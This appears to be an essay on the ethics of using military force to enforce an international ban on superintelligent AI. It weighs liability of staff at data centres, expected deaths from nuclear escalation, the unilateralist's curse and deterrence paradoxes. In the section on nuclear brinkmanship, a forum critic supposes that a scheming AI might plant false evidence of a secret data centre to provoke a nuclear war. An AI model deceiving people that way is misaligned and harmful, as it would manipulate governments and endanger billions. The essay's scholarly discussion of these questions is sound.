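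According to Byrne's (2011) review of the collection *Preemption*, the philosopher David Rodin argues that preventive war is not self-defence, and that nobody can predict its long-term consequences accurately enough to justify it by them. He also attacks a comparison, which Luban drew in a later essay, between states that prepare for war and criminals who conspire. Every modern army plans for fighting, so "active preparation for war can be taken as a given for most states", and if preparation were enough to justify an attack, almost any country would be a fair target.

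Rodin's objection applies to AI with little change. If preparing to build superintelligence made people liable to be killed, thousands of employees in California would be liable today. Supporters of a ban therefore need to say what distinguishes a forbidden project from the industry's ordinary work.

### The people at the data centre

None of these writers was discussing data centres, so applying their views takes some interpretation. The minister is the easiest case. On McMahan's view, people who plan a wrongful threat can be liable long before it arrives, and a minister who knows about the ban and the danger is the nearest equivalent. But he is probably in the capital, so bombing the data centre is likely to miss him, even though he is the person most responsible. McMahan also notes that leaders are seldom practical targets and that attacking them would weaken the useful convention against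 political assassination.

The engineer is a harder case. McMahan argues in a later essay that soldiers in their barracks can be liable to preventive attack if they chose to join the army, they would obey an order to fight, and their government is about to order an unjust war. The engineer is closer to causing harm than these soldiers are, since she is already doing the work, but she may sincerely believe that the model is safe.

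Sincerity may not protect a person who creates a danger. McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car swerves towards a pedestrian because of a freak event. He thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other way to survive, because she chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk to others. He grants that not everyone agrees. Even if McMahan is right, the pedestrian acts when the car is already coming. Nobody may shoot drivers as they leave home, because nearly all their journeys will be harmless.

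A training run falls somewhere between the two. McMahan also imagines a man who is seriously considering murder, which puts his intended victim at a 10% risk of death. McMahan asks why the innocent person should bear that risk if the only chance to stop the man is now. Some AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so the risks can look similar. But the would-be murderer is already doing something wicked, whereas the engineer may have looked at the evidence and honestly reached a different conclusion.

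On McMahan's account, liability also depends on the facts, not on the attacker's evidence. If the model would have turned out harmless, the engineer was never liable, even if her employer hid the site from inspectors. In one of McMahan's cases, friends hire an actor to scare a horror fan by pretending to be a masked killer, and the terrified fan shoots the actor. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the actor had made himself liable to be killed, even though the prank was reckless. Staff who hide a harmless project are in a similar position, and the attackers would probably never find out that it was harmless.

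Anyone who holds a view like McMahan's must also decide how large a contribution makes a person liable to be killed. If a tiny one is enough, the cleaner is liable for keeping the building usable, and so perhaps is the clerk who pays the electricity bill. If only a large one counts, many junior engineers are not liable either. The guard is an intermediate case, because she may be what keeps the inspectors out but may think she is protecting a bank's computers.

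The older theory of just war gives the simpler answer that in peacetime nobody at the data centre has lost their immunity from attack. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* quotes Walzer's view that people lose this immunity "because they pose a danger to other people", which in practice means soldiers at war. Walzer also allowed attacks on munitions workers in their factories, though not at home, but he was thinking of a war already in progress.

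The table shows how the two views would probably apply. Rodin would presumably say that none of the six is liable to preventive force.

| Person | Walzer's view | McMahan's view | How attackers could spare them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Immune in peacetime | Liable if the danger is real and harming him would help avert it | He is probably elsewhere |
| Engineer | Immune in peacetime; perhaps a target in war if she is building a weapon | Possibly liable, more clearly if she knows of the ban and the danger | Warn the staff to leave |
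| Guard | Immune in peacetime; a target in war if she is a soldier | Perhaps slightly liable if she knows what she is guarding | Warn the staff to leave |
| Cleaner | Immune | Almost certainly not liable | Warn the staff, or strike when the building is empty |
| Neighbour | Immune | Not liable | Use sabotage or a smaller weapon |
| Patient | Immune | Not liable | Give the hospital time to move its records |

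### Accepting a risk of deaths and choosing mass death

Supporters of enforcement say they accept a risk of deaths but do not propose acts likely to kill millions. They can defend this distinction in several ways, some stronger than others.

A coalition that bombs a data centre intends to destroy chips, and would be relieved if everyone got out alive. That makes the strike easier to justify than ordinary preventive war, in which soldiers are the targets. McMahan considers Israel's raid on Osirak a strong candidate for a justified preventive attack, partly because he believed it caused no casualties. In fact it killed eleven people, so his reasoning supports bombing an empty building better than it supports the raid.

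Intention doesn't separate limited enforcement from mass killing. A general who used nuclear weapons on data centres in twenty cities could say that he was aiming at the chips and would be glad if the residents survived. His act would still be monstrous because of the number of people he knew he would kill. Walzer thought that attackers must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also try to reduce them, even at some risk to themselves. A coalition that takes this seriously would send saboteurs or warn the staff, although both make the mission harder.

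Probability is a better basis for the distinction. People build dams and fly aircraft over cities, although both will eventually kill somebody, and nobody equates this with murder. Similarly, a strike with a very small chance of starting a nuclear war is different from an act that is likely to start one. People who have to live under a rule can reasonably accept a small risk for a large benefit, but they could hardly accept being among the millions a government expects to sacrifice.

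The risk may not stay small over many strikes, however. Suppose that each strike carries a 2% chance of nuclear retaliation (an invented figure). If the strikes are independent, the chance of at least one nuclear attack over 35 strikes is slightly above 50%. A government that plans to keep striking therefore can't defend its policy by pointing to the low risk of each strike. And if it gives retaliation less weight because it might not happen, it must do the same for extinction.

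Supporters can also point out that a state that retaliates chooses to do so. If Russia fired nuclear missiles at London because someone had bombed a Russian data centre, Russia's leaders would be the ones who killed Londoners. Most people think a kidnapper who shoots his hostages is more to blame than the police who refused his demands. Destroying a city in retaliation for a strike on a data centre would be a terrible crime, whether or not the original strike was justified.

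That puts much of the blame on Russia, but it doesn't excuse an attacker who foresaw the response. Two parties can both be fully responsible for the same deaths. An officer who knows that a hostage-taker will shoot if attacked has to weigh the hostages' deaths before ordering the attack. And if another agent's choice excused the attacker, it might excuse the engineer too, because a superintelligence that killed people would be acting on its own decisions. Anyone who holds the engineer responsible for what her system later does also has to hold the attacker responsible for the predictable response to a bombing.

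Finally, a government that has received a clear warning can comply by closing the site, and if it refuses, it bears much of the responsibility for what happens to its own staff. If the coalition announces the date of the strike, the cleaner can stay at home, and an engineer who stays to finish the run weakens her claim to be spared. But the announcement also gives her employer time to act, and it may copy the model to another site before the strike.

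But the neighbour may have nowhere to go, and the patient may not know where the hospital keeps its records. A warning also loses some of its moral force when the government receiving it sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary, or expects the coalition to find another excuse later. Almost none of the victims of a nuclear exchange would have had any say in whether the data centre closed.

Most of the distinction disappears in Yudkowsky's example, where the allies strike a Russian site although they are certain of a nuclear response. They still aim only at chips, and Russia still makes its own choice and could have complied. But the allies are no longer merely taking a risk, and if they expect the missiles to hit cities, they need the same justification as anyone else who chooses mass death. Calling the strike enforcement may affect how they share the blame with Russia, but it doesn't give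 the people in those cities a reason to accept their deaths.

### Judges before and after a strike

A government that strikes to prevent a future danger decides for itself whether the danger is real. To remedy this, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), published a year after the invasion of Iraq, that preventive force can be justified only within institutions that hold its users to account.

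Under their scheme, a state that wants to strike first signs a contract with a diverse group of other states. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council beforehand and agrees to let an impartial body examine afterwards whether its claims were accurate and its force was proportionate. States that opposed the operation must answer for their claims too, and the findings determine whether they or the attacking states are penalized.

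Powerful countries might ignore an unfavourable verdict, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the attacker could place assets in escrow before it acts, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. They also consider having the Security Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural. A decision would then need nine votes, and a permanent member could not veto its own penalty. If the Council blocked the operation itself, the state planning it could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

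Parts of this would suit an AI treaty. After a strike, investigators could check how many chips the site held, what the surviving logs recorded, and whether the attacker had exaggerated. They could find out who died and whether anyone had warned the hospital. Officials who knew a review was coming would have a reason to present their evidence honestly.

The review still could not check whether the destroyed model would have killed everyone. At best, the panel could ask whether the attackers had reported expert disagreement fairly. Penalties for states that wrongly blocked a strike would be useless in the worst case because nobody would be alive to impose them, although those states would already have had strong reason to care about their own survival. A coalition of democracies would exclude China, which MIRI wants as a founding member, and China would probably regard the coalition as a court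 run by its rivals.

Banta (2020) counts this scheme among the most sophisticated proposals of its kind, but his article's subtitle calls cosmopolitan preventive war a "folly". *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later paper by Buchanan and Keohane, discusses arrangements in which a state agrees in advance to intervention, as a supplement to the Security Council. These arrangements are closer to a treaty whose members accept in advance that others may act against them.

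Compensation should go further than in the 2004 proposal, which would have attackers pay if the review found the strike unjustified. On McMahan's view, the cleaner's family and the injured neighbour have a claim even if the strike was right, because it wronged people who weren't liable. Treaty members could pay into a fund for such people before any strike. This would put some of the financial cost on the governments that benefit from enforcement, though it would not make the deaths acceptable.

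### What a treaty changes for each person

A treaty's clearest moral contribution is that it can turn a dangerous activity into a recognisable offence. McMahan describes a violent husband who will go abroad in two days and is holding his wife captive until then. Two days of captivity would not justify killing him, but the captivity also puts her life in danger and shows what he may do, so McMahan thinks the two threats together can justify it. Cheating on his taxes would not help justify killing him, because it has nothing to do with the danger to her.

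McMahan applies this reasoning to Iraq. If Saddam Hussein had kept forbidden weapons after 1991, he would have broken the ceasefire in a way that itself increased the danger. A member of an AI treaty that hides 100,000 chips and trains far beyond the limit does something similar. A member that files its chip register a week late does not, and one that slightly exceeds a deliberately low limit is closer to the late filer. This also partly answers Rodin, because the breach distinguishes the forbidden project from an industry's ordinary preparations.

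A treaty does less to justify force against those who never joined it. They may know about the ban and behave suspiciously, but they haven't broken a promise. Their liability to attack would have to come from the danger itself and their responsibility for creating it, both of which are disputed.

In the collection that Byrne reviewed, Shue argues that an early attack must be urgent, do no more than remove the danger, rest on solid and well-verified intelligence, and follow principles that other countries can accept. He thinks even these conditions are extremely hard to meet. A treaty's inspectors can help with the intelligence, and a widely accepted treaty can help with the principles, but neither can make a distant danger urgent.

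In some cases a treaty makes killing harder to justify. McMahan explains that the law forbids private people to kill someone to prevent a future attack partly because the police and the courts are supposed to make such killing unnecessary. Inspectors and sanctions would serve the same purpose between states. Without a treaty, a frightened government may be able to say that it has no other way to stop a project, but once inspectors are ready to visit the site, the government has to let them try.

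Consent covers the fewest people. The minister's government may have agreed that others can destroy a forbidden data centre, so he has little ground for complaint if they do. The engineer signed nothing, though she may have known the rule when she took the job. The cleaner may never have heard of it. A government can accept risks for its citizens in many ways, but its signature doesn't make a cleaner or a neighbour liable to be killed. The patient may live in a country that had no part in the dispute.

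Only necessity could justify killing these people, with or without a treaty. The treaty's practical rules, such as keeping AI chips apart from unrelated computers, can protect them more than the government's consent can.

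## Do the expected deaths on each side justify the risk of war?

If a strike kills cleaners, neighbours and patients, only the lives it saves could justify it. Comparing the deaths on each side requires probabilities, because neither extinction nor war is certain. Supporters of enforcement often treat the answer as obvious from the outcomes alone, because a strike might kill hundreds and even a nuclear war would leave survivors, while extinction would kill everyone.

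Let q be the chance that an AI project leads to human extinction if nobody interferes, and r the share of that risk that a strike removes. N is the world's population, w the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, D the number of people that war would kill, and d the number who die in the strike itself. Counting only people alive today, a strike saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

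q × r × N > w × D + d

Suppose that N is 8.2 billion, w is 5%, D is 2 billion, and d is small enough to ignore. The expected death toll is then 100 million, so q × r must exceed about 1.2%. The table shows illustrative values of q and r.

| Chance of extinction (q) | Share of the risk removed (r) | Expected lives saved | More than 100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 82 million | No |
| 20% | 5% | 82 million | No |
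| 20% | 50% | 820 million | Yes |
| 99% | 1% | 81 million | No |
| 99% | 10% | 812 million | Yes |

Two governments that agree on a 20% chance of extinction can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same strike. Public argument is mostly about q, but r matters just as much.

The formula is biased against strikes in one respect, because it counts everyone who dies in the war as an extra loss, although some of them would have died anyway if the AI killed everyone. If q is 99% and the strike removes a tenth of the risk, an 89% risk remains. Only about 11% of the war's victims would otherwise have survived, so the extra deaths fall from 100 million to about 11 million. With the same correction, the strike that removes only 1% of a 99% risk passes easily, and the one that removes 5% of a 20% risk comes out almost exactly even.

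This calculation is sound, but it has the ugly consequence that the surer a government is that AI will kill everyone, the less it counts the lives it puts at risk. People killed in the war would still lose the years they had left before the AI catastrophe, and if the government was wrong about the AI, they would lose the rest of their natural lives too.

### How likely is extinction, and how deadly is nuclear war?

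Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI causes extinction at around 10%. They also cite Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Yudkowsky's estimate is close to 100%.

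These figures are poor substitutes for q. A catastrophe may leave survivors, and the estimates cover AI development as a whole, whereas q applies to one project at one site. If several companies could each cause the disaster, the chance that any one data centre does so is lower than the total. Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, also chose which estimates to cite.

Estimates of D vary even more. *Extinction of the human species* reports one team's finding that more than 2 billion people could die in a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion in one between the United States and Russia. Most of them would starve far from the fighting, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. The next table gives three of the team's scenarios. Its last column adds the deaths from fighting and starvation and shows what q × r would have to exceed if w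 were still 5%.

| Weapons used on cities | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years | q × r needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 0.2% |
| 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 1.6% |
| 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 3.5% |

The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food. In the same models, there would be enough food for everyone even after the 500-weapon war if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world. That war would then kill 164 million people instead of nearly 2.7 billion, and the threshold would fall to 0.1%. Few people would expect such cooperation right after a nuclear war, but the difference between the two death tolls shows how much of D depends on politics.

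A competing group of modellers expects less soot and milder effects. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, doesn't settle the dispute. Its committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. The committee found that uncertainty grows at each step from the explosions to the fires, the smoke, the climate and society's response. It also judged that a country at war would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

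A war over a data centre might also stay small. The National Academies suggest that researchers model four cases, ranging from 2,000 warheads to a single explosion. Suppose the 5% risk consists of a 4.5% chance of a limited exchange that kills a million people and a 0.5% chance of a full war that kills 5 billion. The limited exchange then adds 45,000 expected deaths and the full war adds 25 million. Nearly all the expected deaths come from the full war, which is the outcome planners know least about and may be most tempted to dismiss.

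There is little historical evidence for estimating w, the chance that a strike leads to war, because no state has bombed a nuclear power's most important AI project. But a government can calculate how high w could be before a strike would be expected to kill more people than it saves. If the government believes that q is 20%, r is 50% and a war would kill 5 billion people, that threshold is about 16%. If r is only 5%, the threshold falls to 1.6%. Few governments could honestly claim to know that the chance of a rival retaliating with nuclear weapons was below 1.6%.

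### The same strike with and without a ban

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, others would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for pauses, but a strike on the leading project alone has the same weakness, because the runner-up would take the lead.

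How much destroying one project reduces the risk depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose that five projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing extinction, perhaps because each team might make its own fatal mistake. The total risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Destroying one project lowers it by about a sixth, to 34%. But if any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, destroying one of the five helps only if people use the extra months to stop the others.

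A lone strike therefore makes least sense on the most pessimistic view. Yudkowsky's near-certainty puts q close to its maximum, but his reason for it also pushes r towards zero as long as anyone else can keep building. Under a worldwide ban that other states obey, a single rogue data centre might account for most of the remaining danger, and r could reach 50% or more. A strike on the same target, killing the same people, could then pass only under the ban.

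The bombed state may also rebuild in secret, hurry, and cut back on safety work. Past attacks on nuclear programmes caused some delay, but Iraq's effort grew after one of them. If a strike increases the total danger, r is negative and the strike is not worthwhile for any value of q.

Intelligence agencies can also be wrong about what a building contains. Let p be the chance that the site houses the dangerous project. The expected number of lives saved falls to p × q × r × N, but the expected deaths from war stay the same, because a country that loses a harmless data centre may retaliate just as fiercely. With q at 20% and r at 10%, the expected number of lives saved would be 164 million if p were 100%, and p must be at least 61% for the strike to break even. Many officials would have claimed more confidence than that in the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

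A rival can use the same calculation to justify its own strike, as Luban warned of any general permission to strike first. If each of two strikes has an independent 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, the combined chance is nearly 10%, and probably higher if each side expects an attack. If the ban also closes the coalition's own projects, the rival no longer has this reason to strike.

### Whose estimate should decide?

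If nine experts put the chance of extinction at 1% and a tenth puts it at 99%, the average is 10.8%, and a strike that removed a fifth of the risk would pass. Without the tenth expert, the average is 1% and the strike fails by a wide margin. So averaging lets one person's opinion decide whether to risk a nuclear war. Using the middle estimate avoids that but would ignore the tenth expert even if she had noticed something the others missed.

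In the 2023 discussion of the TIME article, a commenter argued that people who know their estimate is far from other experts' should be very cautious about taking extreme action based on it, even if they have already lowered it because others disagree. Otherwise, some people will take extreme actions that most experts think are harmful. The commenter was less worried about people who urge governments to act, because governments also hear from experts with more typical views. That safeguard fails if a leader listens only to experts on one side.

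*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the problem arises even if nobody is extreme or selfish. In its model, several agents can each take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. If each agent independently has a chance p of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that at least one of n agents takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

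Suppose the action's harm equals the typical error in the agents' estimates of its value (one standard deviation). Each agent then has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 79% with nine, the number of nuclear-armed states.

Article XII of the MIRI draft is open to this problem because it lets any member strike without a prior vote. As more states join, the ban becomes more effective, but it also becomes more likely that some member will wrongly decide to strike. Real governments don't exactly fit the model of the unilateralist's curse. They read many of the same experts, so their errors overlap, which weakens the curse. They also have selfish reasons to want a rival's data centre destroyed.

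The curse applies to building superintelligence too. If ten companies could build it and nine think it too dangerous, the tenth may still go ahead. Supporters of a ban can fairly say that one optimistic company shouldn't decide for everybody, but the same reasoning applies to one pessimistic government.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Agents can share their evidence, or each can ask how likely it is to be right if all the others have decided against acting. In one version of the model with two agents, each should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than about half a standard deviation. With four agents, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. Agents can also keep their own opinions but follow the group's decision. In the model, a majority vote does nearly as well as perfect knowledge.

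This favours voting before any strike, which the 15-seat council in the If Anyone Builds It draft could do. But if members have a veto, one of them can block a good action. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and the Security Council is one of their examples. If any one of five governments can forbid a strike, too few justified strikes will probably happen. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a vote should include everyone an action affects, not just those able to take it. A nuclear winter would starve people in countries that have neither missiles nor AI companies, and no one has proposed giving them a vote.

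Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical evidence for their principle is mixed, since mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good by defying their peers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, builds on this concession. But most of the successes involved publishing something or trying a new idea, and society can usually recover from a bad publication. One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is closer to a preventive strike. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make a bomb and at first told nobody. He later confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off Britain's own project. He eventually decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

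### People who have not been born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If a trillion future people count as much as the living, q × r need only exceed about 0.01% to outweigh 100 million expected deaths. A strike that removed a fifth of a one-in-a-thousand risk would meet that threshold. Nobody can measure a risk that small, so almost any large computing site could qualify as a target, and people could justify a strike by assuming a large enough future population.

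The same reasoning applies to the war, though. Let e be the chance that a nuclear war ends humanity, perhaps through famine and collapse. If the future is vast enough, its loss outweighs the deaths of people now alive. That loss appears on both sides and cancels, so the condition becomes q × r > w × e. With w at 5% and e at 1%, q × r must exceed 0.05%. According to *Extinction of the human species*, nuclear war is unlikely to wipe out humanity directly, so e may well be small. A government that reasons this way could accept billions of deaths as long as enough people survived, which is the attitude in Yudkowsky's deleted post about a viable population.

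Some people object to counting people who would never be born as losses, because someone who never exists can't lose anything. Others find it hard to believe that the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of those alive at the time. Whichever view is right, counting future people is dangerous in practice, because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous number of lives can justify almost any act, and officials who want to strike will find it easy to produce such estimates.

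### Which lives and harms count

The formula gives every life the same weight. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, rejects this way of judging a war. He counts only the benefits that are part of the war's just causes, but almost all of the harms. World War II ended the depression of the 1930s, but that benefit doesn't count because an economic boom can't justify killing. By this standard, a government that bombed a rival's data centre would have to count the medical research it destroyed, but not the commercial lead it gained.

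Hurka also distinguishes causes that can justify a war on their own, such as resisting aggression or stopping genocide, from those that can only add to the case for one. Disarming a country that might attack one day is the second kind, so he concludes that Israel's raid on Osirak was wrong on this view. If the same holds for AI, the billions of lives at stake don't count until the target has done something else that justifies force.

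A defender of using force can reply that preventing extinction is at least as good a cause as preventing genocide. It is certainly as important, but a government committing genocide is already attacking people, while one running a dangerous AI project may not be. A treaty breach might provide the missing just cause for war if it was serious enough. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) warns against letting a trivial wrong make it permissible to fight for aims that could not justify war by themselves. A training run slightly over the treaty's limit would be such a wrong.

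He also gives more weight to harm that people cause, especially intentionally, than to harm they fail to prevent. He writes that many just war theorists would forbid deliberately killing 10,000 foreign civilians to save 100,000 of one's own. He adds much less weight for deaths that an attacker foresees but doesn't intend, such as those in a war that follows a strike. In the original example, q × r would have to exceed 2.4% if such deaths counted double, and 12% if they counted ten times as much. With the tenfold weight, every strike in the first table would fall short of the threshold.

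An attacker might argue that deaths from retaliation count less against its strike because the retaliating state is to blame for them. Hurka tests this argument against the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, which gave NATO a just cause for war. If an enemy's wrongful choice removed all of the attacker's responsibility, NATO would have been justified in intervening even if it knew that nuclear war would follow. Hurka finds this very hard to accept. He considers a compromise that discounts deaths when the enemy merely worsens harm the attacker has caused, for instance by failing to repair bombed waterworks. Nuclear retaliation starts a new process of destruction, so its victims would count in full under this compromise. He leaves open which view is right.

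McMahan argues in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War* that the risk of nuclear escalation may make it impermissible for Ukraine to achieve all its just goals. Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion that has already happened, so a coalition that strikes first because of a forecast can hardly claim more freedom than Ukraine to run nuclear risks.

### When something cheaper would do

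A strike can save far more lives than it takes and still be unnecessary. Hurka's test is to weigh each option's benefits against its harms and compare the results. With q at 20% and r at 50%, the strike on average saves 820 million lives and causes 100 million deaths, a net gain of 720 million lives. Suppose that inspections backed by sanctions would remove only 45% of the risk but would carry only a 0.5% chance of nuclear war. On average they would save 738 million lives and cause 10 million deaths, a net gain of 728 million. The strike therefore fails the test, even though it removes more of the danger from AI.

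Governments can always send one more diplomatic note, as Walzer observed, so Hurka doesn't require them to try every alternative first. They must consider what happens if the milder option fails, including the time the other side gains. If sanctions would take a year to work and the model would be finished in a month, sanctions would remove hardly any risk. But sabotage that wrecks the chips without killing anyone may be as quick as a bomb and much less likely to start a war.

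A government also has to compare a strike with something it may permissibly do, such as stopping its own AI project and offering to negotiate. Hurka argues that a country can't justify a destructive war by saying that it would otherwise fight an even worse one without any just cause. Similarly, a government can't defend a strike by saying that it would otherwise rush to build its own superintelligence, if building one is as dangerous as it claims.

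### The argument over nuclear brinkmanship

Soon after the TIME article appeared in 2023, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued against threatening data centres in nuclear-armed countries. The critic granted that the idea might make sense for Yudkowsky, who was nearly certain of doom, but was writing for readers who thought the risk was much lower.

One of the critic's objections was that a country that failed to obey such a ban might only be trying to help its people. If Uganda tried to build an AI to cure a disease, foreign states whose treaty it had never signed would order it to stop and then bomb it. Another was that an AI already plotting against humanity might want a nuclear war. It could spread false evidence of a secret Russian data centre to provoke the coalition into attacking. In the formula, such an AI would lower p while persuading everyone that p was high.

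The critic also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options, such as spending trillions on making AI safe, cutting off a defiant country's chips or internet access, and imposing sanctions. Estimates of extinction risk made in today's careless world would no longer apply. This is a good objection to using the same q before and after a ban. But a rogue laboratory might ignore the extra safety research, so the risk from that one site might fall much less than the risk from the industry as a whole.

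One reader defended the proposal as ordinary treaty enforcement. Another answered that most treaties rely on sanctions, or on each side's ability to stop complying if the other does. In a related discussion, a supporter pointed out that Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria had not led to war. A sceptic replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia.

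Commenters disagreed most sharply over China. One wrote that greatly increasing the risk of nuclear war was worthwhile if the chance of doom was above 99%, but "absolutely insane" if it was below 20%. The first table shows that neither number is enough to decide the question. The commenter also called bombing Chinese data centres "suicidal", which is a claim about w. If a strike were certain to start a war that killed 5 billion people, q × r would have to exceed about 61% to justify it, so someone who put q at 20% could never support it. Someone replied by asking why China's leaders wouldn't recognise the danger themselves, since they don't want to die either. If they did, China would join the ban and the coalition would have no reason to bomb it.

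The critic's main objection was that the threat would fail. If Xi Jinping threatened to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months, the critic put the chance of American compliance below 1%. Washington would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands. It would be more likely to speed up its research and hide its data centres, and China would then have to back down or start a war.

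The example leaves out the reciprocity and international support that a ban is supposed to add. Xi does not offer to stop China's own research, and no other country joins him. Americans might respond differently if China and every American ally had already closed their largest sites and let inspectors in. But the critic had anticipated a coalition, and argued that the same problem would return if a nuclear power refused to join after all other approaches had failed.

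## Is it right to threaten a strike one hopes never to carry out?

A coalition that threatens to bomb a data centre hopes the threat will make bombing unnecessary. Suppose the threat has a 95% chance of working, and a strike would carry a 5% chance of nuclear war (both figures are invented). Making the threat, and striking if it fails, then creates a 0.25% chance of nuclear war, a twentieth of the risk of attacking outright. But the data centre's owner has little reason to give in to a coalition it thinks is bluffing. The members may therefore need to actually intend to strike, even if some of them think that striking would be wrong.

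In his note of 30 March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that threatening such things and then not having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them. He thought George Orwell would have disagreed, because Orwell cared more about how many people actually died. Philosophers had a similar disagreement about nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

### Kavka's paradoxes

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because leaks or spies would probably expose the bluff. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and the extra fallout might even destroy the human race.

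Kavka argues that the country should still form the intention to retaliate:

1. The intention will very probably prevent the attack, and nothing else is likely to.
2. Retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
3. When enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, people should choose the act with the best expected result, provided it carries at most a small risk of their doing something inherently evil.
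4. Forming the intention has the best expected result, and the risk is small because the country will probably never have to act on it.
5. It is therefore right to form the intention, although it would be wrong to carry it out.

This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows would be wrong. The principle is very plausible. A man whose murder plan fails only because his victim has a heart attack seems as bad as a murderer. A man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult isn't innocent just because the neighbour stays polite. Anthony Kenny and others used the principle to condemn nuclear deterrence. Kenny's *The Logic of Deterrence* describes one camp that would give up nuclear weapons because it thinks nobody could ever morally use them, and another that would keep them as the only safe way to prevent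 a war.

Kavka replies that an intention normally matters because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention also changes what other people do. If the deterrence works, the act never happens. Someone can want to have such an intention without wanting to carry it out.

Kavka also concludes that a rational and good person couldn't form the intention to retaliate, because she would know that she had conclusive reasons not to act on it. To deter the attack, she would have to make herself worse, perhaps through re-education that taught her to value revenge above innocent lives. Kavka thinks it could be right for her to try, and that it could be wrong for a government that already has this outlook to give it up.

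A government can avoid corrupting itself by giving control of the strike to a machine, or to people known to be eager to punish. Using such people to solve Kavka's problem faces a serious practical objection in an AI coalition, because they would also judge whether the intelligence about a suspected site was good enough to act on.

### A building and a population

David Lewis notes in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) that Kavka's paradoxes don't arise in every case of deterrence. They arise only if carrying out the threat would harm innocent people and the threatener would have conclusive reasons not to do so. A threat to destroy an evacuated data centre, far from any homes, in a country without nuclear weapons, may meet neither condition.

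A strike on an AI project could still achieve its aim after the threat had failed. A country that retaliates for a nuclear attack has already lost the cities it wanted to protect, while a coalition that bombs a data centre may still stop the training run. The coalition's members could then intend to strike without intending anything they believed to be wrong. Under the Wrongful Intentions Principle, their threat would be acceptable if the strike was, but any doubt about the strike would also count against the threat.

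The paradox returns if the owner would respond with nuclear missiles. The coalition might then have conclusive reasons not to strike, although threatening a strike could still be useful. A similar problem arises if the owner has already copied the model to another country. Bombing the building would no longer stop the project, so the coalition's only reason to bomb it might be to show others that it keeps its word.

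### From a right to threaten to a right to strike

Warren Quinn's *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985) offers a way to connect the threat and the strike. Quinn writes about prisons, and asks what gives a community the authority to lock up an adult, which would normally violate her rights. He derives the right to punish from the right to threaten, though people usually assume the reverse. He argues that people may protect themselves by threatening wrongdoers, and that if a threat violates nobody's rights, neither does carrying it out.

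To support this, Quinn imagines machines that identify criminals and punish them automatically. If people may switch on such machines to protect themselves, he argues, they may also set up a system in which people choose to carry out the same punishments. In *Reply to Brook* (1994), he adds that the connection works in both directions, so that, other things being equal, someone with a good moral objection to the punishment also had one to the threat. He excludes bluffs, counting something as a threat only if it creates a real risk that the threatener will carry it out.

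A government that hides a forbidden project would have little ground to object to a threat against its chips, so on Quinn's view it would have little ground to object to losing them. But the cleaner and the neighbour would have a good objection to being killed, so they also have one to a threat that puts them in danger. Quinn's argument therefore supports a threat to the machines much more strongly than a threat to the people around them.

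Daniel Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990), objects that switching on the machine is a single act, whereas making a threat and carrying it out are two. He imagines two people on a desert island. One threatens to kill the other if he attacks her. He attacks anyway, fails, and then changes so completely that he could never attack anyone again. A machine would still kill him, but she can choose not to, and she no longer needs to kill him to protect herself. Farrell thinks carrying out a threat requires a forward-looking reason, such as preventing another attack. By that standard, a coalition shouldn't bomb a site whose owner missed the deadline but has since let in inspectors and shut it down.

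Another difference, according to Cogley (2017) in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, is that people who switch on the machine only foresee the harm it will do, while people who punish intend the harm they do.

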